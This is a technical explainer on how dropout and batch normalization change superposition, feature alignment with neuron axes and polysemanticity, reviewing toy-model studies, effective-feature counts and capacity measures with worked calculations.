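The inventors also offered pictures of neurons' incoming weights as evidence. Hinton and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 500 neurons and displayed the weights of 100 random neurons from the first layer. With dropout, the weights looked simpler and resembled pen strokes, while those from standard training were difficult to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues reported a similar contrast in the autoencoders described earlier. Hinton and colleagues also capped the length of each neuron's incoming weights in their dropout networks, so dropout may not account for the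 whole difference.

The pattern is less clear in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks that learn the probability distribution of their inputs. When Srivastava and colleagues trained two of these on handwritten digits, the features were sharp and stroke-like without dropout and coarser with it. The machine trained with dropout also had very few dead neurons. The penalty derived above doesn't strictly apply to these machines, but pressure toward equal loads would also leave few dead neurons, because it would shift some of the load to unused ones.

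The ReLU penalty may explain the autoencoder's cleaner features. Without dropout, a large share of activations were well above zero, as they would be if the network had mixed neurons with positive biases. With dropout, the activations had a sharp peak at zero. The fall in average activation is weaker evidence than this peak, because a ReLU network can shrink its activations and enlarge its outgoing weights without changing its output or the penalty, but this rescaling can't create a peak at zero. Comparing the learned biases of the two autoencoders would directly test the explanation.

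## What does dropout do to superposition in toy models?

Storing more features than neurons never improves a linear autoencoder's performance, so the equal-load penalty derived for it can't show how dropout affects superposition. A toy model from Elhage and colleagues can show this because it has a ReLU at its output. Two small studies on the forum LessWrong added dropout to this model's hidden layer. In both, dropout usually reduced superposition, and at high rates it turned the remaining features towards the neuron axes.

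### The ReLU output model

The model passes $n$ features through a smaller hidden layer of $m$ neurons and tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction of feature $i$. As in the linear autoencoder, the weights are tied and the hidden layer has no activation function. In the artificial training data, each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ adds to the loss.

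When features are dense (rarely zero), the model represents its $m$ most important features in orthogonal directions and ignores the others. As features become sparser, it stores more of them, often beginning with antipodal pairs, which are two features pointing in opposite directions. If the first feature of a pair is active, the reading for the second is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. One dimension can serve both features as long as they are rarely active together. With five equally important, very sparse features and two neurons, the five directions form a regular pentagon. A fully active feature then produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbors, and a slightly negative bias removes most of this.

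Elhage and colleagues summarize how tightly a model packs its features by the number of dimensions per feature:

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\sum_i \lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

A stored feature has a squared length of about 1 and an ignored one about 0, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. $D^*$ is 1 when every stored feature has its own dimension, and ½ when they are all in antipodal pairs.

Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change this model's output. If $O$ is a rotation, $W$ can be replaced with $OW$ because $(OW)^{\top}(OW) = W^{\top}W$, so a pentagon can sit at any angle to the neuron axes. Dropout places a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones between the two copies of the weights, which makes the result depend on how the features sit relative to the axes. This makes a privileged basis possible, but we can't tell from this alone whether features will move towards the axes or away from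 them.

### Fewer features in superposition

In May 2023, Edoardo Pona compared models with and without dropout on the hidden layer. With five features and two neurons, the models without dropout behaved as Elhage and colleagues had described, arranging the features in a pentagon when they were sparsest. The models with dropout arranged features at most in antipodal pairs and never stored all five. Their features also lined up with the neuron axes.

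Even so, a neuron aligned with an antipodal pair isn't monosemantic, because it is positive for one feature and negative for the other. In a pentagon, each neuron responds to at least four of the five features. Dropout therefore reduced the number of features per neuron in this example, but only to two.

Larger models, with 20 features and five neurons, showed the same tendency. A dropout rate of 40% weakened superposition when features were sparse, but it also made the reconstructions worse. At 15%, superposition and accuracy were both between their levels at 40% and without dropout, and longer training did not close the gap in accuracy.

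Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain why the dropout model had less superposition. A less accurate model might have learned fewer features, so Pona stopped training a model without dropout when it was only as accurate as the dropout model. The model without dropout still had much more superposition.

The exception was dense features of unequal importance, where dropout slightly increased superposition by making the model weakly represent the less important features it would otherwise have ignored. This effect disappeared when all features were equally important. The effect also occurred without the output ReLU, so it doesn't depend on the ReLU filtering out interference. Pona suggests that dropout weakens both the important features and the interference they receive, so adding another feature does less harm.

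Both LessWrong studies also report that dropout generally increases the number of dimensions per feature ($D^*$). This is weaker evidence of reduced superposition than it seems, because $D^*$ can rise while the model still stores the same number of features in the same number of dimensions. Suppose a model stores four features on two neurons as antipodal pairs, and dropout scales up the surviving neurons, as it does in common software. If one feature is active at a time, the loss is lowest when each direction has a squared length of $1-p$, where $p$ is the dropout rate. At a dropout rate of 40%, the squared lengths sum to 2.4, so $D^*$ is 0.83, compared with 0.5 without dropout. Neither study reports whether its dropout used this scaling. Pona also noticed that $D^*$ did not match the charts of individual features in the dense case, and attributed this to weakly stored features.

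Other measures avoid this problem. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model without dropout, counts features with a participation ratio. The ratio depends on how evenly the lengths are distributed, so it stays the same if all the weights shrink by the same factor. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that requires overlapping directions and a decoder that can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Applied to these models, this definition would distinguish features that dropout removes from those it only shrinks. The finding that no more than four features remained on two neurons doesn't depend on $D^*$.

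### Does spreading a feature out make it more fragile?

Pona offers a tentative explanation for the loss of superposition. If a feature is spread over $n$ neurons, dropout leaves all of them on with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The more neurons a feature uses, the more likely dropout is to drop at least one of them. At a dropout rate of 40%, a feature on one neuron keeps it in 60% of training steps, while a feature on five neurons keeps all five in only 8%. Superposition tends to spread features over several neurons, so dropout should discourage it.

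This argument wrongly counts every disturbance as equally bad. When dropout removes a neuron, a feature stored only on that neuron is lost completely, but the reading of a feature spread evenly over that neuron and four others falls by only a fifth.

We can include the size of the damage for a layer that stores two features per dimension as antipodal pairs. Suppose one feature is fully active, the biases are zero and dropout does not scale up the surviving neurons. If $w$ is the feature's direction and $q$ is the share of its squared length on surviving neurons, there are two sources of error:

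1. The model reads the active feature as $q$ instead of 1, which gives a squared error of $(1-q)^2$.
2. The surviving part of the activation no longer points exactly along $w$, so the model also gives some inactive features positive readings. For each other pair, the ReLU blocks one reading and passes the other. Their squares add up to $q - q^2$.

The total error is $1-q$. Since each neuron survives with probability $1-p$, the average of $q$ is $1-p$ and the average error is $p$, regardless of how many neurons carry the feature. The table shows this for a dropout rate of 40%.

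| Neurons carrying the feature | Chance of being untouched | Chance of being completely lost | Average total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 36% | 16% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 8% | 1% | 0.4 |

Spreading a feature across more neurons makes dropout damage it more often but less severely, and the two effects cancel exactly. The formula $(1-p)^n$ is correct, but it does not explain why dropout would reduce superposition or why features would align with the neuron axes.

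In the discussion below the post, Pona gives the more promising explanation that dropout makes each feature's direction vary from step to step, so features can't be packed as closely. For example, if two neurons represent five features as a pentagon and dropout removes one neuron, the five directions collapse onto a single line, and neighboring features can then differ only in strength.

A rough calculation shows how much this increases the error. Suppose five equally important features share two neurons and only one is active at a time. The model can store four in antipodal pairs and ignore the fifth, or store all five in a pentagon with well-chosen weights and biases. An error of 1 means the model does no better than ignoring every feature.

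| Dropout rate | Average error with antipodal pairs | Average error with a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | about 0.05 |
| 15% | 0.32 | about 0.22 |
| 40% | 0.52 | about 0.49 |

Without dropout, storing the fifth feature reduces the average error by 0.15. At a dropout rate of 40%, it reduces it by only 0.03.

The pentagon also has a drawback that this table doesn't show. When two features 144 degrees apart are equally active, they nearly cancel, and the model outputs values close to zero for both. Five of the ten pairs in a pentagon are this far apart, whereas the antipodal arrangement has only two pairs that cancel. Without dropout, the benefit of representing a fifth feature outweighs this drawback once features are moderately sparse. Dropout makes that benefit much smaller, so features would have to be much sparser before a pentagon was worthwhile.

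According to this calculation, a pentagon should still appear at a dropout rate of 40% if the features are sparse enough, but Pona never saw one. Perhaps the features were not sparse enough, or training failed to find the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues warn that models with two hidden neurons are hard to train. They trained each one several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. Pona does not mention repeated training runs.

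Copying a feature to a second neuron would protect it from dropout, but this model has fewer neurons than features, so every copy takes up space that another feature could use. Marshall and Kirchner's coding-theory argument for mixed codes is strongest in crowded layers like this one, but their argument allows any decoder, while the toy model must read features with the same weights it uses to write them.

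### Towards the neuron axes or away from them?

The other LessWrong study tested whether dropout creates a privileged basis, a question from Neel Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*. It trained many models with two hidden neurons and equally important features. For each model, it plotted the direction of the feature with the longest weight vector as a point on a circle. Without dropout, the points were spread evenly around the circle, as the model's rotational symmetry would suggest.

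When each feature was active in 20% of inputs, low dropout rates moved the points away from the neuron axes, while rates above about 50% moved them onto the axes. High rates also aligned the points with the axes in models with more hidden neurons. With dense features, the effect was much weaker or absent. The author had expected dropout either to do little or to push features away from the axes, and had no explanation for the reversal.

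A calculation for a simpler case suggests an explanation. Suppose two neurons store four equally important, very sparse features as two antipodal pairs, at an angle $\theta$ to the neuron axes. When only one feature is active, the average error equals the dropout rate $p$ at every angle, so two smaller effects determine which angle is best.

One effect favors features that are turned away from the neuron axes. Suppose two features from different pairs are active and dropout removes a neuron. If the features are on the axes, one of them disappears. If they are at an angle, the model still receives a mixture of both, and the reading for one of them is sometimes negative. The ReLU raises this reading to zero, which is closer to the correct value. Without the ReLU, the average error would be the same at every angle.

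Biases have the opposite effect. When dropout removes an active feature, a small positive output is a better guess than zero, so a small positive bias helps. A feature on an axis is lost with probability $p$, but a feature shared equally between two neurons is lost only with probability $p^2$. Positive biases are therefore more useful when features are on the axes. When features are off the axes, positive biases also add to the false readings that dropout causes.

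If each feature is active with a small probability $\varepsilon$, turning the pairs away from the axes by a small angle $\theta$, in radians, changes the average loss by approximately

$$-2\,\varepsilon^2\,\theta\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so turning the features away from the axes lowers the loss. Above 50% it is positive, and turning them raises the loss. The best angle is about 25 degrees at very low dropout rates, falls to about 7 degrees at a rate of 40%, and reaches zero at 50%.

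This matches the reversal in the experiment, but the exact agreement at 50% may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes much sparser features than the study used and considers only antipodal pairs. The calculation also shows why "dropout aligns features with neurons" is too general. In this model, alignment depends on the dropout rate, feature sparsity, and what the output layer does with the remaining signal.

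The calculation may also reconcile the two studies. Pona reports alignment in models with a dropout rate that appears to have been 40%, whereas the other study found it only above about 50%. Features 7 degrees from the axes would look almost aligned in a plot of five arrows, but a plot of many models could reveal a consistent gap. Another difference is that Pona's examples of alignment included features of unequal importance, while the other study made all features equally important so that none would affect the orientation more than another. Neither study varied importance and dropout rate together to find out which caused the difference in results.

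### What kurtosis adds

As further evidence, a comment below the study of alignment reports that the kurtosis of the hidden activations rises with the dropout rate. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution.

Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis to detect a privileged basis in the transformer residual stream. If features point in random directions in a wide layer, each feature contributes a little to many neurons, and the activations for one input should look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Features that line up with neurons give a few neurons very large activations, which raises the kurtosis above 3. A value of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because the features themselves might have normally distributed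 strengths.

It is unclear from the comment whether dropout was switched off for the measurement. If dropout sets normally distributed activations to zero with probability $p$, their kurtosis becomes $3/(1-p)$. At a dropout rate of 50%, it would be 6 even if no feature had moved towards an axis. The result therefore supports alignment only if dropout was off when the activations were recorded. The toy layers may also have been too narrow for the argument about random directions to apply.

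Adam can create a privileged basis without dropout, and it also raises kurtosis. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports values more than 100 above normal. But the optimizer is unlikely to explain the alignment in the toy models, because their features showed no preferred direction when the dropout rate was zero. This comparison is stronger evidence than kurtosis that dropout caused the alignment.

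### Later work

Both toy-model studies are informal posts without peer review, and neither gives a statistical estimate of how much its results vary between training runs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either one. Researchers' interests may have shifted. According to a note later added to Nanda's list, work on sparse autoencoders has substantially changed which problems matter.

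In a later bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Plettscher created artificial data with known features and examined dropout together with pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a network. Plettscher found no definite effect of pruning on polysemanticity, and the thesis's main findings don't cover dropout.

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) reports the closest experiment on a trained classifier. It treated each hidden neuron in a digit classifier as either on or off and searched for groups of neurons whose joint state strongly influenced the output. As the dropout rate increased, the groups became smaller, and more neurons were redundant with them. The smaller groups are consistent with features moving towards individual neurons. The extra redundancy suggests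 copying, which a digit classifier has more room for than a toy model with fewer neurons than features. But the method doesn't identify the features, so a small group could still carry several of them.

The toy model's design also limits how far its results apply. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that shapes such as the pentagon are at least partly specific to it. *Alternative Models of Superposition* changes the loss to count errors only on active features, so it does not penalize false readings for inactive ones. The resulting model fits dozens of features into two dimensions without an activation function. Dropout makes a pentagon less favorable partly by increasing these false readings, so it could affect superposition quite differently in a network where they do little harm.

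## Can dropout make neurons more mixed while the layer stores fewer features?

Neurons can become more mixed while the layer stores fewer features. Suppose four neurons each store one of the features $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. If training with dropout makes them store $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$ instead, the layer stores half as many features, but two of its neurons are now mixed. Bereska and colleagues think something similar happens in trained networks, but they measured only the number of features, so the mixing remains an assumption. If it does happen, that would reconcile their finding that dropout reduces the number of features with Marshall and Kirchner's argument that dropout makes neurons polysemantic.

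### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each of a layer's activation patterns as a combination of a few learned directions. For direction $i$, they add up the strength $|z_{i,s}|$ with which it is active on every input $s$, and divide by the total for all directions:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

These shares sum to 1. The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of their entropy:

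$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^H$$

If three directions have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, then $H$ is about 1.04 and $F$ is about 2.83. Three equal shares would make $F$ exactly 3, so a direction that the layer uses less than the others adds less than one feature to the count. The measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons, $N$, which is about 1.41 in this example if the layer has two neurons.

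Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a ratio above 1 means superposition. But $F$ can be too low when shares are very uneven. Three features with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an $F$ of only 1.48, and a ratio of 0.74 on two neurons, although three directions in a two-dimensional space must overlap. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether a particular one has superposition.

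It also can't detect mixing. If the autoencoder finds the right directions and the layer uses them equally, $F$ is 2 for both the plain and rotated codes, which use two neurons. $F$ is also 2 for both the copied code and the mixed code $(a, b, a+b, a-b)$, which use four.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, each with 20 features and five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. They calculated each model's superposition from its weights, then estimated it again using a sparse autoencoder trained only on the activations. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. This is better evidence than the usual tests of sparse autoencoders, which have no known features to compare with. According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several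 of those tests.

The feature count can depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, the list of directions it can use. Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary from 32 to 1,024 directions for a network with 64 hidden neurons. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the count leveled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into several narrower ones. A penalty of 10 suppressed features altogether. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings.

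### Dropout in networks that compute parities

The dropout experiment used a task with a limited number of useful features. Each input has 12 random bits, divided into three groups of four, and three more bits that select one group. The network must predict whether the selected group contains an odd number of ones.

The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 ReLU neurons, with dropout on that layer at rates from 0 to 90%. Bereska and colleagues trained each configuration from five random starts and fitted three sparse autoencoders per configuration. As the dropout rate rose, accuracy fell and the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The loss of features was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

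This agrees with the toy-model studies, including *superposition and dropout*, in which dropout usually reduced superposition. The parity networks are a different kind of test because they have to compute something from their inputs, not just compress and rebuild them.

Bereska and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A feature spread across several neurons can survive dropout, but it leaves less room for other features, so the network drops the less essential ones. Each neuron may still help represent several of the remaining features.

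The parity task is simple enough to check whether a shortage of neurons is plausible. Let $s$ be the number of ones in the selected group. Four ReLU neurons can compute its parity exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$$

This equals 1 when $s$ is 1 or 3, and 0 when $s$ is 0, 2 or 4. The selecting bits can switch off the neurons for the other two groups, so 12 neurons are enough for the whole task. A layer of 16 has only four spare neurons for copies, and at a dropout rate of 50% only eight neurons stay active on average. A layer of 128 has room for ten copies of each of the 12. Trained networks may use a different solution, but the calculation shows why dropout would harm the narrowest ones most.

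### How redundancy uses up capacity

"Capacity" has several meanings in this literature, and Shi and colleagues distinguish seven. The coding-theory argument measures capacity in bits. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, instead measure the fraction of a dimension that a layer devotes to each feature. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its capacity is

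$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The denominator includes a term for feature $i$ itself and grows with every other feature whose direction overlaps with that of feature $i$. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In an antipodal pair with equal lengths, each feature has a capacity of ½. In the triangle code, each of the three features has a capacity of $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, so their capacities add up to 2, the layer's number of dimensions.

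Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can't exceed the number of neurons. When the code is redundant, their proof gives a tighter limit, which is the number of independent directions the layer uses. The next table applies this limit to four neurons, assuming that the features are equally strong and the layer uses them equally.

| Code | Features | Total capacity | $F/N$ | Neurons carrying more than one feature |
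|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a, b, c, d)$ | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| $(a+b, a-b, c+d, c-d)$ | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| $(a, a, b, b)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $(a, b, a+b, a-b)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Redundancy reduces the total capacity available to all features because some neurons repeat what others carry, and it doesn't increase the capacity of a feature that already has a capacity of 1. If dropout removes $k$ of a layer's $N$ neurons, the remaining $N-k$ can provide a total capacity of at most $N-k$. A network that has to work with half of the layer's neurons missing can therefore rely on at most half of the layer's capacity.

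So the capacity accounting supports the first half of the explanation, that redundancy leaves less room for features. It gives no reason to expect mixing, since copying and mixing use the same capacity. Rotating a layer doesn't change any $C_i$, so even a feature with a capacity of 1 may be spread over many neurons.

Less capacity also doesn't always mean fewer features, because each feature can get a smaller fraction of a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to divide capacity in a network whose neurons square their inputs. The network's task is to add up the squares of all the features, weighted by importance. At the optimum, slightly more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has only a fraction of a dimension. Features that would benefit more than these already have a full dimension, and features that would benefit less have none.

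The following table uses their formula for four features with importances of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each active in about 16% of inputs.

| Dimensions available | Importance 1 | Importance 0.6 | Importance 0.4 | Importance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.1 | 0 |

With three dimensions, two features each have their own dimension. Reducing the number of dimensions to one removes the least important feature and makes the other three overlap. A tighter limit on dimensions can therefore remove features while making the remaining ones interfere more. $F/N$ might not reflect the extra interference, because $N$ counts all the neurons, including those that only provide redundancy.

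The effect depends on how sparse the features are. In this model, if they are active often enough, sharing a dimension never helps, and reducing capacity only removes the least important features. Scherlis and colleagues did not study dropout, though, and treating dropout as a reduction in the number of dimensions is a simplification.

### Did the networks simply learn less?

Accuracy may instead have fallen because dropout slowed or disrupted training, so that the networks never learned some of the features. Parity is particularly prone to this because any three of the four bits in a group give no information about the answer without the fourth. All the networks trained for 300 passes through the data, so those with more dropout got no extra training to compensate.

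Accuracy would also fall under the capacity explanation once a network started to lose useful features, so the fall doesn't rule it out. Comparing networks of equal accuracy, as Pona did for the toy model, would help separate the two explanations, but the parity experiment doesn't include this comparison. Reporting accuracy for each group of bits would also help, because it would distinguish a network that had mastered two groups and guessed on the third, scoring about 83% overall, from one that was slightly worse on all three.

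In wide networks, the number of effective features could fall without the network losing anything useful. Without dropout, such a network may solve the task with many slightly different neurons, which the autoencoder counts as separate features. Zhang and Xu found that dropout makes neurons' incoming weights cluster in a few directions. If that happened here, near-duplicates would become exact copies, and the autoencoder would count each set of copies as one feature.

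The measurement might exaggerate how much dropout reduces the number of features. If all of a layer's activations shrink by half, the sparse autoencoder's squared error shrinks to a quarter but its L1 penalty only to a half, which has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A strong enough penalty suppresses features, and dropout did shrink activations in Srivastava and colleagues' autoencoder. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also trained sparse autoencoders on differently trained versions of a network, but first put each version's activations on a standard scale. Bereska and colleagues describe no such step for the parity networks.

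The bigger gap is that nobody counted how many features each neuron responded to in these networks. Marshall and Kirchner's measurements don't fill this gap, because they can't distinguish copied codes from mixed ones. Bereska and colleagues call all their findings of this kind preliminary and exploratory. The number of effective features did drop in small networks on one task, but it is so far only a plausible interpretation that neurons became more polysemantic while superposition decreased.

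### A comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training also seems to affect narrow and wide networks differently, which would make the capacity explanation more convincing. It trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to resist them.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial changes in their inputs, because an attacker can exploit the interference between features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* supports this with toy models, reporting a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. However, the models differed in how sparse their features were, so the correlation alone doesn't show that superposition caused the vulnerability. If superposition does cause it, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

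Bereska and colleagues tested adversarial training on classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. When a network had only two classes to tell apart, the training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by as much as 60%. The effect also depended on network width. Fully connected networks with eight hidden neurons lost features on every version of the digit task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.

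They explain this by how much room the network has for its task. A network with room to spare adds features that help it resist attacks, while a crowded one keeps fewer features, which interfere less with each other. Some results don't fully fit this explanation. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. In a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, early layers lost up to half of their features while the last ones gained up to four times as many, so a single number for the whole network can hide opposite changes in different layers.

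Dropout and adversarial training both reduced the number of features most in narrow networks, but dropout did not increase the number even in the widest parity networks. One possible reason is that a network uses spare neurons to copy existing features under dropout and to represent new ones under adversarial training. Another is that the parity task has few additional features worth learning, whereas images have many. Measuring effective features under dropout in the same image classifiers, with two classes and with ten, would help decide between these explanations.

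### Measuring mixing and feature counts together

A better experiment would use a task whose features are known and unambiguous. Parity isn't ideal because a neuron that responds when at least three bits in a group are on is monosemantic if the feature is "at least three ones", but polysemantic if each bit is a feature. It would be simpler to give the network independent, sparse inputs and have it compute a separate nonlinear function of each one, so that each input is one feature.

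Researchers could train such networks at several widths and dropout rates, from several random starts, and save copies throughout training so that they could compare networks at equal accuracy. With dropout switched off and activations on a standard scale, they would then take three measurements:

- the number of effective features;
- the number of inputs that substantially change each neuron's activation;
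- the number of neurons that carry nearly the same signal as another neuron.

The explanations make different predictions for these measurements when accuracy is equal.

| What dropout does | Effective features | Inputs per neuron | Duplicate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a redundant mixed code | Fewer | More | Little change |
| Creates clean copies | Fewer | No more than before | More |
| Only slows learning | Little change | Little change | Little change |

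Image classifiers have no list of true features, so the second measurement would need an estimate. Dreyer and colleagues split the images that most strongly activate a neuron into two groups and score how different the groups are in meaning. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a stricter score. It combines three tests of whether a neuron's strongest activations form distinct groups that match class labels or concepts, and compares each result with what random data would give. The score multiplies the three results, so a neuron needs high results on all of them to count as clearly polysemantic. *CoE* (2025) averages a similar score over a whole layer, which would be easy to compare with $F/N$.

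Like network dissection, these scores use only a neuron's strongest activations, so they could miss that a neuron that responds strongly to dogs also responds weakly to bridges. To detect this, researchers would need to sample weaker activations as well, or delete the neuron and check whether the network gets worse at recognizing both.

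## How does normalization change which directions features take?

Bau and colleagues guessed that their AlexNet lost detectors because batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which evens out differences in scale and lets the network easily rotate its axes during training. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because conv5 also lost detectors when they rotated it artificially.

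Batch normalization does not whiten or rotate activations, so it could turn features away from the neuron axes only by changing which weights training finds. In transformers, too, normalization does little directly to align features with the neuron axes, and most of the alignment seems to come from the optimizer.

### Why batch normalization does not rotate the axes

Batch normalization leaves the correlations between neurons in place, unlike full whitening. Suppose two neurons have variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Batch normalization halves the first neuron's activations (before any learned gain), so both variances become 1, but the correlation stays at 0.8. Removing the correlation would require mixing the two neurons.

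Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, examined a layer of a ResNet-18 with batch normalization and found that its channels were still fairly strongly correlated after normalization.

The operation by itself also can't change a unit's dissection score. Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive gain and adding a shift doesn't change their order, so the same 0.5% of positions pass the unit's threshold. A ReLU afterwards makes little difference if the unit is active at more than 0.5% of positions. A negative gain would reverse the order, but it wouldn't mix one unit with another.

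The intuition could still be right about training. Without batch normalization, a channel with large activations dominates any mixture that includes it, so evening out the scales might make mixing easier. But that doesn't create an incentive to mix. If the two features have equal variance, so do the two neurons in both the plain and rotated tiny codes, so batch normalization doesn't favor either code.

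If training rotated the features, the missing detectors should still exist as combinations of channels. Researchers could test this by searching conv5 of a batch-normalized AlexNet for directions that match the missing labels. Finding none would suggest that the network had learned different features.

### Does batch normalization make neurons fire more often?

Batch normalization might instead encourage mixing by making neurons' activations rise above zero on more inputs. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed.

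When a ReLU follows batch normalization, the gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ help to set the firing rate. *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?* (2020) writes it as

$$P(\gamma \hat x + \beta > 0)$$

where $\hat x$ is the normalized input to the ReLU. If $\hat x$ has a normal distribution and the gain is positive, the rate depends only on $\beta/\gamma$, the shift in standard deviations. The last column of the table assumes features that are each present in 2% of inputs, independently of one another. It gives the largest number of them that a neuron could respond to, every time they occur, without exceeding its firing rate.

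| Shift in standard deviations | Share of inputs on which the neuron fires | Most features it could respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 34 |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18 |
| −1 | 16% | 8 |
| −1.5 | 7% | 3 |
| −2 | 2% | 1 |

A neuron that fires on half of all inputs could respond to many unrelated features, but it could also respond to just one common feature, such as "outdoors". A neuron that fires on only 7% of inputs could respond to three unrelated rare features.

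A zero shift also doesn't force a neuron to fire half the time, because the inputs to a clean detector for a rare feature aren't normally distributed. Suppose the neuron's value before normalization is 1 when the feature is present, in 2% of cases, and 0 otherwise. Batch normalization turns these values into 7 and about −0.14, so with a zero shift the ReLU fires only when the feature is present. Batch normalization therefore permits clean, sparse detectors, and the hypothesis has to be that training is less likely to reach them from a starting point where most neurons fire half the time.

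According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), neurons in untrained networks fire on half of their inputs on average, with or without batch normalization. But in layer 50 of a network without batch normalization, each neuron was either always on or always off, whereas with it most neurons fired on about half of the inputs. An always-on ReLU neuron behaves like a linear one, and an always-off neuron contributes nothing, so batch normalization gave the network more useful neurons. This effect may be much weaker in AlexNet, which has only five convolutional layers.

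The evidence from trained networks is somewhat more favorable. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) cites a study by Pretorius and colleagues that compared fully connected networks trained with and without batch normalization. The networks with batch normalization had less sparse activations and tended to generalize better. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the study measured how often neurons fired, not what they responded to.

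However, batch normalization doesn't keep the firing rate near one half throughout training. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that transformers with ReLUs end up with far fewer than half of their activations above zero. It also reports that ResNets, which use batch normalization, become sparse, though less so. The two kinds of network differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of normalization.

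Batch normalization can even make neurons stop firing permanently. In *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?*, most of the affected units stopped firing during the first several hundred training steps, when the learning rate rose suddenly. Dead units can't detect anything, so they would also lower a dissection count without making any unit more polysemantic. Bau and colleagues don't report how many units were dead in their batch-normalized AlexNet.

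Denser firing would also fit the lower class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues found under batch normalization. Researchers could test the hypothesis properly by training otherwise identical networks with the shift fixed at several values and comparing how many features each unit responds to. If firing rate matters, a shift of −1.5 should restore many of the lost detectors.

### Whitening a layer and choosing its rotation

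Chen and colleagues built a layer that does whiten its activations, and then chose the rotation deliberately. They call the method concept whitening. It replaces a batch normalization layer and needs example images of each concept, such as "airplane" or "bed". It has three parts:

1. Subtract each channel's mean and multiply the activations by a whitening matrix $W$, so that every channel has variance 1 and no two channels are correlated. If the covariance matrix is $D\Lambda D^{\top}$, with eigenvectors in $D$ and eigenvalues in $\Lambda$, then $W = D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^{\top}$.
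2. Multiply the result by a rotation $Q^{\top}$. The activations stay white whatever the rotation, so the method is free to choose one that puts concepts on the axes.
3. Train the network on its ordinary task with $Q$ fixed. Every 20 batches, feed it the concept images and adjust $Q$ so that images of concept $j$ produce larger activations on axis $j$.

The second step shows why the 2017 intuition was partly reasonable. Once a layer is white, whitening doesn't favor one set of axes over another, so something else has to determine them, such as the ReLU, the optimizer or, here, labelled examples.

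Concept whitening had little effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues took four image classifiers already trained on Places365, replaced one batch normalization layer in each with a concept whitening layer, and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points.

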